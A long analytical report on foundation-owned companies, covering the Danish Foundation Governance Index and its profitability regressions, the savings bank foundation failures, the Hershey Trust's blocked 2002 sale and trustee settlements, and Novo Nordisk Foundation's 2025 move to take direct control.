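Foundations that control companies have paid for much of the research on foundation ownership. Steen Thomsen, an author of most of the studies above, holds a chair that the Novo Nordisk Foundation helped to endow. According to Copenhagen Business School's *Novo Nordisk Foundation Professor of Enterprise Foundations*, the foundation's five-year grant also paid for an associate professor, a doctoral student and a postdoctoral researcher. Schröder and Thomsen's acknowledgments list nine more funders, including the Carlsberg, Lundbeck and Ramboll foundations. Thomsen's 2026 review was published for the Carlsberg Foundation's 150th anniversary.

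There is no sign that the funders shaped the results, and the Copenhagen researchers have published findings that don't help the funders, including that small firms have poor returns and that changing to foundation ownership has no effect on a company. Funding can still influence which questions researchers ask. They have written a great deal about whether foundation-owned companies are profitable, and much less about whether foundation boards do what their charters require.

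Work from outside Copenhagen is somewhat less favorable. Franke took part in both German studies. The first found no shortfall in returns, and the second, which covered more firms over a longer period, found a slight one. Draheim and Franke counted a firm as foundation-owned even if the foundation had only 2% of the votes or capital, but the foundation had a majority of the votes in 112 of their 164 firms. Dzansi found Swedish foundations about as good as other large owners. None of these researchers found the severe inefficiency that agency theory predicts, so funding is unlikely to explain the main result.

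### What profits can show about capture

Decades of normal profits are evidence against gross mismanagement. Profits would probably have been lower if managers had taken over most foundations and used them to live comfortably at the company's expense. Draheim and Franke looked for signs of this in top managers' pay, comparing 55 foundation-owned firms with 192 others. Pay per board member was no higher at the foundation-owned firms, although total pay for the management board may have been slightly higher.

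A captured foundation can still own a profitable company. The foundation's directors might give grants to their friends, or let the founder's relatives choose the company's chief executive, without affecting the company's return on assets. Draheim and Franke suggest that employees also gain influence when owners are weak. They found that foundation ownership raises spending on labor much as German law does by giving workers up to half the seats on a company's supervisory board.

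In the income-generating model, payouts are a better measure of how well a company serves the mission than profits, because the charity can spend only what the company pays out. Draheim and Franke found that German foundation-owned firms paid out less than similar firms. Bosch, Mahle and Körber, profitable companies owned by charitable foundations, paid out about 3%, 4% and 10% of their net income, compared with about 40% for large listed German companies. Whether such low payouts indicate capture depends on each charter.

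In the socially oriented model that Eldar and Orberg describe, higher profit can be a sign that a firm is neglecting its social purpose. A lender that shifts from poor borrowers to richer ones would probably count as a success in any comparison based on return on assets.

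## Differences among Danish foundations: does distance from managers matter?

Foundation-owned firms earn about as much as other firms on average, but some earn far more than others. The foundations also differ in how separate they are from their companies. Some have the same directors as the company, who simply declare which of their meetings are foundation meetings. Others have their own directors, offices and staff. Hansmann and Thomsen tested whether companies do better when their foundation keeps more distance from them.

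Hansmann and Thomsen started with a government list of about 1,100 foundations and selected those that held more than half the votes in a company with at least 50 employees, DKK 30 million in assets or DKK 40 million in sales. After excluding banks, they had 110 firms, which they followed from 2003 to 2008. The median firm had 256 employees, so most of the sample is much smaller than Novo Nordisk. The detailed figures come from their 2018 manuscript. They again report a "strong and robust relationship" between a foundation's structure and its firm's performance in the version published in 2021.

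Comparing foundations with one another avoids having to match each foundation-owned company with an ordinary one. It also holds directors' incentives roughly constant, so bonuses or the fear of dismissal can't explain why some companies do better.

### Scoring a foundation's distance from its company

The Foundation Governance Index is the number of points a foundation earns on six yes-or-no features. Hansmann and Thomsen called what they were measuring "managerial distance" in an early draft of the study, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013).

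Two invented foundations show how the scoring works. The Fused Foundation owns all of a pump maker and nothing else. The same five people make up both boards, the foundation uses the company's address, and its charter lets it fund only engineering scholarships. The Distinct Foundation holds 60% of the capital and 85% of the votes in a lock maker whose other shares trade in Copenhagen. One of its seven directors sits on the lock maker's board. The foundation has an office across town, also owns a shipping company, and can give to any good cause.

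| Feature | A foundation earns a point if | Fused | Distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board separation | No more than two of its directors sit on the company's board | 0 | 1 |
| Private minority owners | Others own part of the company, and their shares do not trade publicly | 0 | 0 |
| Listed shares | Some of the company's shares trade on a stock exchange | 0 | 1 |
| Multiple companies | It owns more than one company | 0 | 1 |
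| Physical separation | Its address differs from the company's | 0 | 1 |
| General charitable purpose | Its charter supports charity in general, not just particular fields | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **0** | **5** |

Five is the highest possible score, because a company's minority shares can't be both private and listed. The average in the sample was 2.1.

Hansmann and Thomsen had a reason for each feature. Directors who sit on both boards have to supervise themselves. Minority shareholders and a public share price put pressure on the foundation's board. A foundation with several companies can compare them and credibly threaten to sell one. A separate office may help directors see the company from outside. Directors who want money for charity have a reason to care about profit.

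The scoring is rough in places. A foundation with three directors gets the board separation point even if two of them sit on the company's board. A foundation that gives only to medical research gets no point for charity, although it may be more committed to its cause than one that can give to anything. Hansmann and Thomsen concede that they may have scored this feature in the wrong direction. They also admit that weighting every feature equally is somewhat arbitrary. When they used a statistical procedure to set the weights, the results were similar but generally weaker.

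The index mainly measures distance from managers, who are only one of the groups that might capture a foundation. None of its features measures independence from the founding family or self-dealing by trustees. Having outside investors raises a foundation's score, although Eldar and Orberg consider them the greatest danger to a nonprofit owner with a social mission.

### Higher scores and higher profits

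For each of the six features, firms whose foundation had it did better on average than firms whose foundation did not, though the difference for private minority owners was too small to be meaningful. The shares below are of observations, each covering one company in one year.

| Feature | Share of observations with it | Return on assets without it | Return on assets with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board separation | 41% | 3.8% | 6.4% |
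| Private minority owners | 29% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Listed shares | 13% | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| Multiple companies | 27% | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Physical separation | 24% | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| General charitable purpose | 73% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Most of the gain comes at the top of the index. Firms whose foundations scored 0, 1 or 2 earned between 2.9% and 4.1% on their assets. Returns were 6.1% at a score of 3, 9.7% at 4 and 12.6% at 5. But only 13% of observations had a score of 4 or 5, equivalent to about 14 firms.

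Board overlap was high in most of the sample. The two boards overlapped completely at 39% of firms, and only 7% had no overlap. Firms with some overlap, but no more than 25%, were the most profitable, earning 9.4%, compared with 4.0% for firms with complete overlap and 3.5% for firms with none.

Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that one or two shared directors keep the foundation informed while leaving it independent. That is plausible, but profits did not rise steadily as overlap fell. Every group outside the 25% band earned between 3.5% and 4.5%, so the pattern depends on one group with 16% of the observations. The averages are also not adjusted for company size. Two shared directors make up 25% of a foundation's board only if it has at least eight members, and the average board had six. Some firms in the most profitable group may therefore have done well because they were large.

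Hansmann and Thomsen dealt with this problem by using regressions that compare firms while holding size, age, industry and year constant. Firms whose foundations scored one point higher on the index had a return on assets 1.1 percentage points higher on average. The index has a standard deviation of 1.2, so a typical difference between foundations corresponds to about 1.3 percentage points of return, which is large relative to the average return of 5.0%. The 1.1-point estimate is imprecise, though, and its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 1.9 points.

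The result changed little after accounting for debt, the size of both boards, and the number of managers and employee representatives on them. Higher scores were also associated with faster sales growth, which counts against the idea that distant foundations raise returns by limiting investment in their companies.

Firms earned about 2.5 points more when a member of the founding family sat on the foundation's board, which complicates the idea that distance is good. Hansmann and Thomsen identified relatives by surname, so they missed anyone with a different name. Relatives may watch the company more closely, or they may stay involved longer when it is doing well. Either way, family members on a board don't seem to hurt profits, but this result doesn't show whether the family receives money that should go elsewhere.

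Firms earned about 2.8 points less when the foundation had its own full-time chief executive, as 36% of foundations did. This fits poorly with Hansmann and Thomsen's argument, since a foundation with its own chief executive should be more distinct from its company. They suggest that a chief executive who deals with the company all day may come to identify with it and lead the board to do the same. A foundation might also hire a chief executive because its company is in trouble, a possibility they did not test.

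### Replacing chief executives

If distance helps a foundation supervise managers, its company should be quicker to replace a weak chief executive. About 6.5% of the chief executives in the sample left each year. Hansmann and Thomsen compare this with 17% in Kaplan and Minton's study of US companies, and 7.9% for private companies in a study by Gao, Harford and Li. The 7.9% figure is the fairer comparison because most of the Danish firms were unlisted, although it leaves out executives in their first two years.

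Each additional index point multiplied the odds of a change by 1.6. For a company with a 6.5% chance of replacing its chief executive in a given year, one more point would raise the chance to about 10%.

Hansmann and Thomsen also found that the index mattered more when the previous year's profits were low, as we would expect from an owner that pays attention. By their estimates, one more point on the index roughly doubled the odds of a change at a company that had broken even, but multiplied them by only 1.4 at a company with a 10% return.

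The evidence for this difference is thin. It was statistically significant only at the looser 10% level, and the analysis covered 343 observations, which at the average rate of turnover means fewer than two dozen departures. Hansmann and Thomsen also had no data on executives' ages and could not tell dismissals from retirements. A foundation that persuaded a failing executive to retire would look the same as one where a good executive retired by choice.

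### Did distance cause the profits?

Profits could produce a high score, rather than the reverse, because a profitable company can more easily list its shares and its foundation can more easily buy a second business or rent an office. Hansmann and Thomsen accept that this may explain part of the relationship. They say the simple gaps in profit look too large to be a direct effect of distance, and they don't believe a foundation could nearly double its company's return by removing one shared director.

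Hansmann and Thomsen mainly reply that most foundations arrived at their structure by accident. The founder's family and friends shaped the first board, and later directors kept the structure they inherited. Foundation directors told them that they had given little thought to how the structure might affect the company. The wide variation in overlap fits this account, because directors who all knew the best arrangement would presumably have adopted it.

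But a structure that arose by accident can still be connected to profit. For example, a founder with able friends outside the company may have appointed an independent foundation board and also left behind a better business. The argument that structures arose by accident is more convincing for board overlap than for a stock market listing or ownership of several companies, which usually result from a business decision.

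To examine timing, Hansmann and Thomsen also reconstructed the index for 1998 for the 84 companies with the necessary information. Each additional point on the index in 1998 was associated with a return 1.3 points higher in 2003 to 2008. Profit in 1998 did not predict later profit, and firms that were more profitable in 1998 had slightly lower index scores later. If success led foundations to adopt more distant structures, we would expect those firms to have higher scores.

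This is their best evidence that structure affects profit, but it has two weaknesses. They concede that profits in a single year are erratic, and that an average over several years before 1998 might have given a different answer. The structures also barely changed, so the 1998 score is nearly the same measurement as the later one. If something about a company's origins produced both its structure and its profits, an earlier score would predict later profits just as well.

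Following the same companies as their scores changed would be a stronger test. Hansmann and Thomsen ran a version of it with company fixed effects, which compare each company only with itself at other times. The estimated effect fell from 1.1 points to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. But scores varied little within a company, with a standard deviation of only 0.23, about a fifth of the difference between companies. The result is compatible with anything from a loss of 1.9 points of return to a gain of 2.0, so it neither supports nor contradicts the main finding. The evidence therefore comes from comparing different companies, which also differ in ways that weren't measured.

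It is also hard to say which features matter. When Hansmann and Thomsen entered all six features separately, only private minority ownership had even a weakly significant effect, although it had made almost no difference in the simple averages. The large advantage of listed firms disappeared. Board separation had an estimated effect of about 1.3 points, but this could be due to chance.

They defend the index by removing one feature at a time. The other five still predicted profit, though less reliably when the feature removed was board separation or the separate address. They conclude that the features work as a group. That may be right, but with only 110 firms and features that tend to occur together, the regressions can't show which ones a founder should choose. Someone who wants an independent foundation has some reason to limit board overlap, but much less reason to expect a particular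 gain from it.

Research on ordinary companies is another reason for caution, because economists have found no reliable link between independent directors and performance. Hansmann and Thomsen think foundations may differ because nobody can remove their directors, which makes them more independent than directors who answer to shareholders. They also think ordinary companies may have chosen boards that suited them, which would leave no link for researchers to detect. A repeat of the Danish study would now face the same difficulty, because a comply-or-explain rule has since discouraged majority overlap and foundations now choose their boards more carefully.

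### Less influence for managers, or more loyalty to the founder?

Hansmann and Thomsen offer two explanations for the relationship, assuming it is at least partly causal. One is that distance keeps the company's managers from co-opting the foundation's directors. The other is that distance makes the directors think of themselves as the founder's heirs, the "virtual owners" of the theory, and so work harder.

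If distance works by keeping managers out, a founder who wants to prevent capture should concentrate on who sits on the board. If it works through loyalty, the founder's reputation and how directors understand their job may matter as much, and an independent board with no attachment to anyone could end up doing little.

Protection from managers could explain why some foundations do better than others. Hansmann and Thomsen prefer the loyalty explanation because it also explains why directors with no financial stake make any effort at all.

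However, every feature in the index could work in either of two ways. A separate office, for example, might keep managers at a distance or remind directors that they have a distinct role. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare foundations with the same structure but different attachments to their founders, and Hansmann and Thomsen had no measure of founders' reputations.

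Some of their other results offer hints but don't settle the matter. Firms with family members on the foundation's board had higher profits, which fits the loyalty explanation, since relatives may keep the founder's wishes in view. Firms whose foundations had a full-time chief executive had lower profits, which fits co-optation better. Profits did not differ between older and younger companies, so there is no sign that loyalty fades with time, but a company's age is a poor guide to how well its directors remember the founder.

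### The savings banks that chose their owners' boards

The Danish savings banks seem at first to offer a way to separate the two explanations, because no entrepreneur founded their foundations. *Lov om finansiel virksomhed §§ 207-210*, guidance from the Danish financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, describes how a new company took over a savings bank's assets and liabilities when the bank converted under the 1988 law. A foundation held shares in the new company. In a reply to Folketinget, the Danish parliament, the minister for business explained that the foundation's purpose was to continue the savings bank's business through that company.

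The law also took away the foundations' distance from the management of the banks they were supposed to supervise. The bank's board had to appoint a majority of the foundation's directors from among its own members, as the minister told the Danish parliament in 2011. According to Hansmann and Thomsen, the bank's chair also had to sit on the foundation's board.

The danger was greatest when a bank lent money to its own foundation. For example, a foundation might borrow DKK 100 million from its bank when its only assets are shares in that bank, worth DKK 150 million. The shares cover the loan at first, but if the bank runs into trouble and they fall to DKK 60 million, the foundation can't repay DKK 40 million of it. The bank then loses more money when it can least afford to, and its shares fall again.

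Something similar happened at ebh bank. According to Finanstilsynet, the bank grew quickly after taking over a property investment group in 2001 and collapsed in November 2008. A lawyers' summary from Finansiel Stabilitet (2009), the state company that winds up failed banks, describes very large loans to the ebh foundation. The foundation's main asset was a stake of about 45% in the bank, so the safety of the loans depended on the bank's own share price. The foundation also went bankrupt, and lawsuits over its collapse were still under way in July 2011, when the minister declined to comment on them (Økonomi- og Erhvervsministeriet, *Besvarelse af spørgsmål 128 alm. del*, 2011).

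At Eik Banki, a Faroese bank, the same people sat on the boards of the bank and of the foundation that owned most of it, so they could approve both a purchase by the foundation and the bank loan that paid for it. Finanstilsynet (2013) found that by mid-2010 the bank had lent the foundation more than 20% of the bank's capital base. The foundation had spent the loan largely on poor-quality assets bought from the savings bank before the conversion, so in reality the bank's own shares were the security.

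Folketinget, the Danish parliament, changed the rules with *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om visse erhvervsdrivende virksomheder* (2011). The government proposed that members of the bank's board could make up only a minority of the foundation's board. An amendment went further and barred the bank's chair from it altogether. The committee that examined the bill welcomed this and hoped that the bank's other leading figures would stay off the foundation's board too. Hansmann and Thomsen report that lawmakers knew of their preliminary results as well as the bank failures.

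Eik Banki is more direct evidence against overlapping boards than the regressions are, because it shows how a shared board can do damage. The wider record of the savings banks is harder to interpret. They had neither a founder for directors to admire nor a foundation board independent of management, so their failures fit both of Hansmann and Thomsen's explanations.

### Profit is not the mission

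The most important limit of Hansmann and Thomsen's study is that it measures profit. The index includes charity only as a purpose written into the charter, and doesn't record how much a foundation gave away or to whom. Thomsen has questioned whether profitability should be the only measure of these firms' performance.

Distance from managers might also help a foundation hold a socially oriented company to its mission, but a finding about returns can't show that it does. Even in the income-generating model, a foundation's score doesn't show whether it carries out its mission. The invented Distinct Foundation could earn all five points and own a lock maker with a 12% return, yet leave all the profit in the business. The Fused Foundation could score zero and earn 4% on its pump business but still pay for engineering scholarships every year, as its charter requires.

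## The Hershey Trust: a blocked sale and the conduct of trustees

In 2002, the trustees who control the Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, tried to sell it and gave up within eight weeks. The case shows what a board did when its charity's interest conflicted with the wishes of people who depend on the company, something statistics on Danish foundations can't show.

### A school that controls a chocolate company

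Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine, who had no children, founded a boarding school for orphan boys in Pennsylvania in 1909. In 1918, after Catherine's death, he gave the school's trust nearly everything he owned, including shares in his company then worth $60 million. The public learned of the gift five years later from the *New York Times*. The school now takes boys and girls from poor families and charges no tuition.

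The Milton Hershey School Trust holds the school's endowment, and the Hershey Trust Company manages it as trustee. The school's managers come from the trust company's board, so one small group runs the school, invests its money and votes its Hershey shares. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) calls them all the trustees. Like Novo Nordisk, Hershey has two classes of shares with different voting rights. According to Kurie's *From Chocolate to ChatGPT*, the trust holds about 28% of Hershey's equity and 80% of the votes, an arrangement that the 1969 tax law allowed to continue.

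The founding deed requires the trust's income to go only to the school. It gives the trustees "full power and authority" over investments and doesn't require them to keep the company. Hershey's trustees therefore had a real choice about selling, unlike the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

The trustees wanted to sell to reduce risk. In 2002, Hershey shares made up 57% of the trust's assets and produced 40% of its investment income, so a jump in cocoa prices could hurt the school. Klick and Sitkoff illustrate the problem with an example of ten companies that have the same expected return and the same risk, and whose returns are unrelated. A fund split equally among the ten has the same expected return as a fund invested in one, but a tenth of the variance. The trustees had also watched technology shares collapse and Enron fail. In December 2001, the office of the Pennsylvania attorney general, who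 supervises the state's charities, reportedly urged them to diversify.

### Eight weeks in 2002

On July 25, 2002, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the trustees planned to sell the trust's controlling stake. Richard Lenny, the company's chief executive, told employees the news with tears in his eyes and said he disagreed with the trust. Residents, workers and former pupils organized a campaign called "Derail the Sale". They feared that a buyer would close plants in the town of Hershey, which Milton Hershey had built around his factory. Six former trustees spoke out against the plan, including Richard Zimmerman, who had run the company.

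The attorney general, Mike Fisher, was the Republican candidate for governor that November. Both he and his Democratic opponent opposed the sale. In August, Fisher asked the local Orphans' Court, which has jurisdiction over the trust, to require its approval for any sale, and then to stop the trustees from selling while it considered the question.

Zimmerman was Fisher's main witness at the hearing on September 3. He expected a buyer to cut duplicate jobs and close the less efficient plants, probably starting with the main Hershey factory, which was almost a hundred years old. The trustees' investment adviser testified that their portfolio was twice as risky as a typical college's, but admitted that it had always produced enough income for the school. The judge blocked the sale the next day. In his written opinion, he cited the likely harm to employees and the community, and called the sale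 "excessive and unnecessary for any foreseeable needs of the Trust".

The trustees appealed, and in their briefs the two sides disagreed about whom a charitable trust is for. Fisher argued that the public at large was the trust's ultimate beneficiary, so the trustees could not run it in a way that harmed the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a charity achieves its purpose, in this case raising and educating poor children. They did not count the jobs supported by a charity's investments as part of that benefit. Fisher conceded that the trust had imprudently concentrated its wealth in one company, but said it did not need to fix this within days or weeks.

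The trustees met on September 17, before the appeal court had ruled. Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, had offered $12.5 billion in cash and shares, or about $89 a share, and had promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury had jointly offered $10.5 billion. The trustees' chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. After ten hours, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The next day, the appeal court upheld the injunction by four to one, although it considered only whether the judge had any reasonable grounds for granting it.

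In November, Fisher announced that ten of the seventeen trustees would leave, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Four people from central Pennsylvania replaced them. The state also passed a law that requires trustees of charitable trusts to consider how their investment decisions affect the local community. They must also notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling a founder's controlling stake in a listed company. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary to keep the company viable and prevent a serious loss of trust assets, or to avoid harm to the charitable purpose.

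### What investors thought the trust's control cost

Klick and Sitkoff used Hershey's share price to estimate what the trustees' control was costing. Their method, an event study, measures how far a share moves on the day of some news beyond what the general market would explain. They first looked at the 100 trading days before the announcement to see how Hershey's daily return usually followed that of the S&P 500 index. This gave them a formula for any later day:

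expected return = λ + φ × market return

Here φ measures how strongly Hershey's shares move with the market, and λ is their average return when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | The *Journal* reports the plan to sell | 25.3% | −0.2% | 25.5% |
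| September 4 | The judge blocks the sale | −4.1% | 0.6% | −4.7% |
| September 18 | Investors learn that the trustees have given up | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

(The last row is off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

The abnormal return on July 25 was 21 times the standard deviation of earlier abnormal returns, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Shares in three other food and confectionery companies also rose unusually that day, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 22.6%. Klick and Sitkoff also ran the same calculation for 600 randomly chosen days. Compared with those days, the returns on the days of the announcement and the cancellation were still clearly unusual, but the fall on the day of the injunction was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

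To convert the first result into dollars, they multiplied 25.5% by the company's market value on July 25, $10.7 billion. That gave a loss of about $2.7 billion for all shareholders, including roughly $850 million for the trust, or 15% of its assets. These figures are too high because the $10.7 billion already includes the jump in the share price, while the 25.5% gain is measured from the company's earlier value of about $8.5 billion. Using the earlier value gives a loss of about $2.2 billion for all shareholders and $700 million for the trust.

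The share price is less clear evidence of how well the trustees had supervised the managers. Klick and Sitkoff argue that trustees with more than three-quarters of the votes should already have made the managers run the company as profitably as possible, leaving little for a new owner to improve. They think concern for the school's income had made the company too cautious. After the Second World War, for instance, Milton Hershey's successor rationed chocolate and stored cocoa beans when he could have built more capacity.

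However, a buyer may also pay extra for a well-run company, because it hopes to save money by combining the two businesses or because its managers want to run a bigger company. Klick and Sitkoff accept this, but reply that trustees who turn down such a price still give up money the trust could have had. That is a fair point about the school's finances, but a high bid still doesn't show that the trustees were lax, let alone that managers had captured them.

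Hansmann and Thomsen object that the study covers one incident at one company. They point out that Klick and Sitkoff's own charts show Hershey's shares doing much better than its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years around the blocked sale. They add that Hershey has outperformed consistently for at least 35 years. Klick and Sitkoff warn against assuming that other trusts lose as much.

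Both sides could be right about the numbers, because Hershey could have beaten its rivals for decades and still been worth more to Wrigley than to its existing shareholders. Hershey's record also depends on the years and the index chosen for comparison. In October 2007, the chairman of the trustees complained that Hershey's share price had grown at half the rate of the S&P 500 since January 2002.

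### Who captured whom?

Milton Hershey left no descendants who could take over the trust, and outside investors gained from the prospect of a sale. The company's managers opposed the sale, and the trust's ownership protected them from a takeover. But the trustees pursued the sale against the chief executive's wishes, which a board captured by management would have been unlikely to do.

Kurie writes that many residents thought the trustees were a small, insular board pursuing projects beyond the school. They had some reason to think so, because in 1999 the trustees had asked a court to let them spend $25 million a year on a research and teaching institute, and the court had refused. But the money from a sale would have gone to the trust, and the trustees would have lost control of a famous company. Judging by the proposed sale alone, the trustees look more independent than self-serving.

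The town and the attorney general got what they wanted. The deed gives local children first preference for places at the school, but it gives the town no claim on the trust's investments. Klick and Sitkoff blame Fisher, whose office had pressed the trustees to diversify. Fisher was running for governor and later ran television advertisements claiming to have saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs, but he lost the election. Klick and Sitkoff quote the charity law scholar Evelyn Brody's joke that, to cynics, "A.G." stands for "aspiring governor". Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* accuses Fisher and the courts of turning basic principles of trust law upside down.

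Kurie is more sympathetic, and describes a community that made the state act when a closed board ignored it. In Florida Trend's *Business Beat*, a local official, August Memmi, replied to Klick that outsiders may not understand what the town would lose: "If Hershey goes away, we lose that identity." That loss would have been real, but the trust's control was an expensive way to prevent it. If the trust lost $700 million, the cost was about $55,000 per resident. It also did not protect the jobs for long. In 2007, the company announced that it would cut 1,500 jobs and open a factory in Mexico.

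Neighbors who depended on the company and a politician who wanted their votes, Fisher, diverted this nonprofit owner from its deed. Lists of who might capture a foundation usually leave both out. Fisher's part is more troubling because his office was supposed to hold the trustees to the deed. The trustees share the responsibility because they could have waited for the appeal court to rule before they voted.

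We also don't know how much the children lost. The trust's income already exceeded the school's costs, and the school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963. Another $700 million would have helped poor children only if the trustees had decided to admit more of them. Eldar and Orberg judge income-generating firms by whether the money reaches its beneficiaries. By that test, four decades without growth in enrollment are at least as worrying as the blocked sale.

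After 2002, the trustees stopped trying to sell the company but still intervened in how it was run. In late 2007, they forced a shake-up in which Lenny stepped down and much of the company's board was replaced. They also promised publicly to keep control, which ended informal merger talks with Cadbury. By then their chairman was LeRoy Zimmerman, a former state attorney general and one of the lawyers who had advised opponents of the 2002 sale.

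### Pay, extra seats and a golf course

The attorney general's office also investigated the trustees' own conduct after the school's alumni association accused them of conflicts of interest. A law firm acting as special counsel found the charges groundless in 2000, but the alumni called its report biased. Fisher announced a settlement in July 2002, within a week of the news about the sale.

In 2011, former board member Robert Reese accused the board of financial irregularities. According to Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees*, he withdrew the charges when the board did not retain him, but the attorney general's office kept investigating, without public hearings. One question was why a charity for poor children had bought a golf course. The trustees had spent $17 million to buy and develop it, and another $8.6 million on Pumpkin World, a roadside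 market next door.

Kathleen Kane, who had since become attorney general, did not find that the trustees had breached their duties with either purchase, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Settlement ends Hershey charity probe imposes rules on board* (2013) reported. She imposed no penalties, but the settlement, the third in 11 years, lowered the trustees' pay and limited how many seats they could hold on the boards of related organizations. Even if the purchases were lawful, they may have been a poor use of the school's money, and without hearings the public had little chance to judge the trustees' reasons.

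Trustees could also earn fees by sitting on the board of the Hershey Company or of Hershey Entertainment and Resorts, a local business in which the trust has a large stake. A trustee with such a seat has a personal reason to oppose a sale, because a new owner would probably take the seat away. Nobody has shown that this affected a decision at Hershey, but fixed fees for foundation directors are meant to avoid this sort of conflict.

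Disputes continued after the 2013 settlement. *Pa. Asks 3 Board Members to Resign From Hershey Trust* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2016) reports that the attorney general's office sent a letter that year seeking three resignations and telling the charity to reduce pay as it had agreed in 2013. Local newspapers had also been looking into expenses. The Daily Herald (2016) repeats their figures of $6.9 million in payments to the board over three years and $362,000 for travel, meals and lodging over two and a half. One weekend meeting at a New York hotel cost $18,000. For a board of ten, the payments average about $230,000 a year per member.

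Two inquiries had cleared the trustees of breaking their conflict-of-interest policy, as Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School* notes. They nevertheless signed a much stricter agreement in July 2016. FOX43's *Office of Attorney General reaches agreement with Hershey Trust Company* (2016) reprints the attorney general's own summary, which includes these terms:

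- Trustees may serve for at most ten years, with a possible one-year extension. Three named trustees had to leave by the end of 2016 and two more by the end of 2017.
- Basic pay is $110,000 a year, or at most $80,000 for trustees who also sit on the board of the Hershey Company or the resorts company. The chair can receive up to $30,000 more.
- No more than three trustees may sit on the Hershey Company's board at once, and none may sit on all three related boards.
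- The trustees must give the attorney general's office 30 days' notice before they elect a new member, and disclose any relationship between the candidate and current trustees.
- They must also give notice of property deals worth more than $250,000.

The agreement also banned first-class flights, spa treatments and travel for relatives at the trust's expense. With other departures, the trust expected to appoint up to nine new members by the end of 2017, according to Reuters' *The Hershey Trust Will Discuss a Major Board Overhaul This Week* (2016).

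These terms make it harder for trustees to enrich themselves or stay for decades. They are looser on board overlap, since a foundation with three shared directors would not get the board separation point in Hansmann and Thomsen's index. None of the terms in the summary sets a number of pupils or a level of spending. The notice of new members gives an elected official's office an early chance to object to people joining a self-appointing board, though not a veto. That may keep out trustees' friends. Given what happened in 2002, an attorney general could plausibly also use it to keep out anyone who favors a sale. When her office announced the agreement, Kane was under indictment for leaking grand jury information and lying about it. She was later convicted and resigned.

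### The Mondelez offer and the trust today

In 2016, while the trustees were negotiating with Kane's office, Hershey received another offer, of about $23 billion from Mondelez. Hershey had tried to buy Cadbury in 2010 but lost to Kraft, which later put much of Cadbury into the new company Mondelez, as Econlib recounts. The Hershey Company's board, which included three trustees, unanimously rejected Mondelez's offer. Any sale would also have needed the trust's approval, and Hirsch and Roumeliotis (2016) suggested in *Hershey Trust reaches in-principle reform agreement* that settling with the attorney general might clear the way for a new takeover approach.

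The refusal shows much less about the trustees than the 2002 vote did. The deed still allowed them to sell, but under the 2002 law the attorney general could make them prove in court that a sale was necessary. Half of them were also about to leave. In those circumstances, trustees might have turned down a good price whether they cared only about the school or wanted to keep their seats.

The trust still controls the company. Kurie points out that the deed has never required this and that each generation of trustees has chosen to keep control. At the time of the 2013 settlement, the endowment was about $10 billion and the school had about 1,800 pupils, or more than $5 million per child. By October 2026, the trust's assets had grown to about $23.6 billion (Tiarsmith, 2026, *In 1918, Milton Hershey Quietly Put About $60 Million In Stock*).

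## Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg: two ways for a foundation to use control

Hershey's trustees tried to give up control of their company, but outsiders stopped them. In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation tightened its control. It had long promised to leave Novo Nordisk to an independent board, but it used its votes to make its own chair the company's chair. Other shareholders could object but couldn't block the change, because the foundation has 77% of the votes.

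### The arm's-length policy

The Novo Nordisk Foundation described its approach to ownership in *Foundation Governance*, a February 2020 policy. Novo Nordisk and its sister company Novozymes, now part of Novonesis, were to have independent boards. The foundation would support a majority of independent directors and a chair with no ties to the foundation. The foundation's chair and vice chair would meet the two companies' chairs several times a year.

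The charter requires the foundation to give these companies a stable basis for their business and research. The foundation's board chose to do this by keeping its distance, so it can make an exception. The foundation can't sell its A shares, and it may give up its majority only in a capital increase or merger that it considers necessary to keep the companies competitive. If the foundation is unhappy with how Novo Nordisk is doing, it has to act through the company's board.

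The foundation's own board has ten members. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *FAQ* on governance, employees of the Novo companies elect three of them, and existing members elect the other seven from candidates proposed by a small nomination committee. Of those seven, two must have worked in the Novo companies, two must have a background in medicine or natural science, and two must know business but be independent of the group. A majority of the seven must be independent, and four currently are.

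The seven serve one-year terms, although Denmark's recommendations for foundations call for at least two years. The foundation says one-year terms make it easier to coordinate succession across the group. Short terms are less of a check on directors than they appear, because most of the people who decide whether to re-elect a director are colleagues who face the same vote. Board members can also replace their chair each year by simple majority.

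Lars Rebien Sørensen has chaired the foundation since 2018 and leads its nomination committee. He was Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016.

### From a falling share price to a new board

The weight-loss drug Wegovy, launched in 2021, briefly made Novo Nordisk Europe's most valuable company. The company then lost market share in the United States to Eli Lilly and to pharmacies selling copies of its drug. In May 2025, it announced that Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, Sørensen's successor as chief executive, would leave. Redacción Médica's *Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen deja la presidencia de Novo Nordisk* (2025) links his exit to a fall of more than 53% in the share price.

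Sørensen then joined the company's board as an observer and expected to become a full director in 2026 (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*). Over the summer he pushed for a quick choice of chief executive, and in July the board chose Mike Doustdar, a longtime employee. Novo Nordisk issued a profit warning the same day, and its shares fell by as much as 30%. In September, Doustdar announced 9,000 job cuts, about 11% of the workforce, more than half of them in Denmark.

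In August, Novo Nordisk's board and the foundation had said they agreed about the company's future. According to BioSpace, Sørensen later told investors that they had agreed only on "the candidates" and had at first disagreed about replacing Jørgensen.

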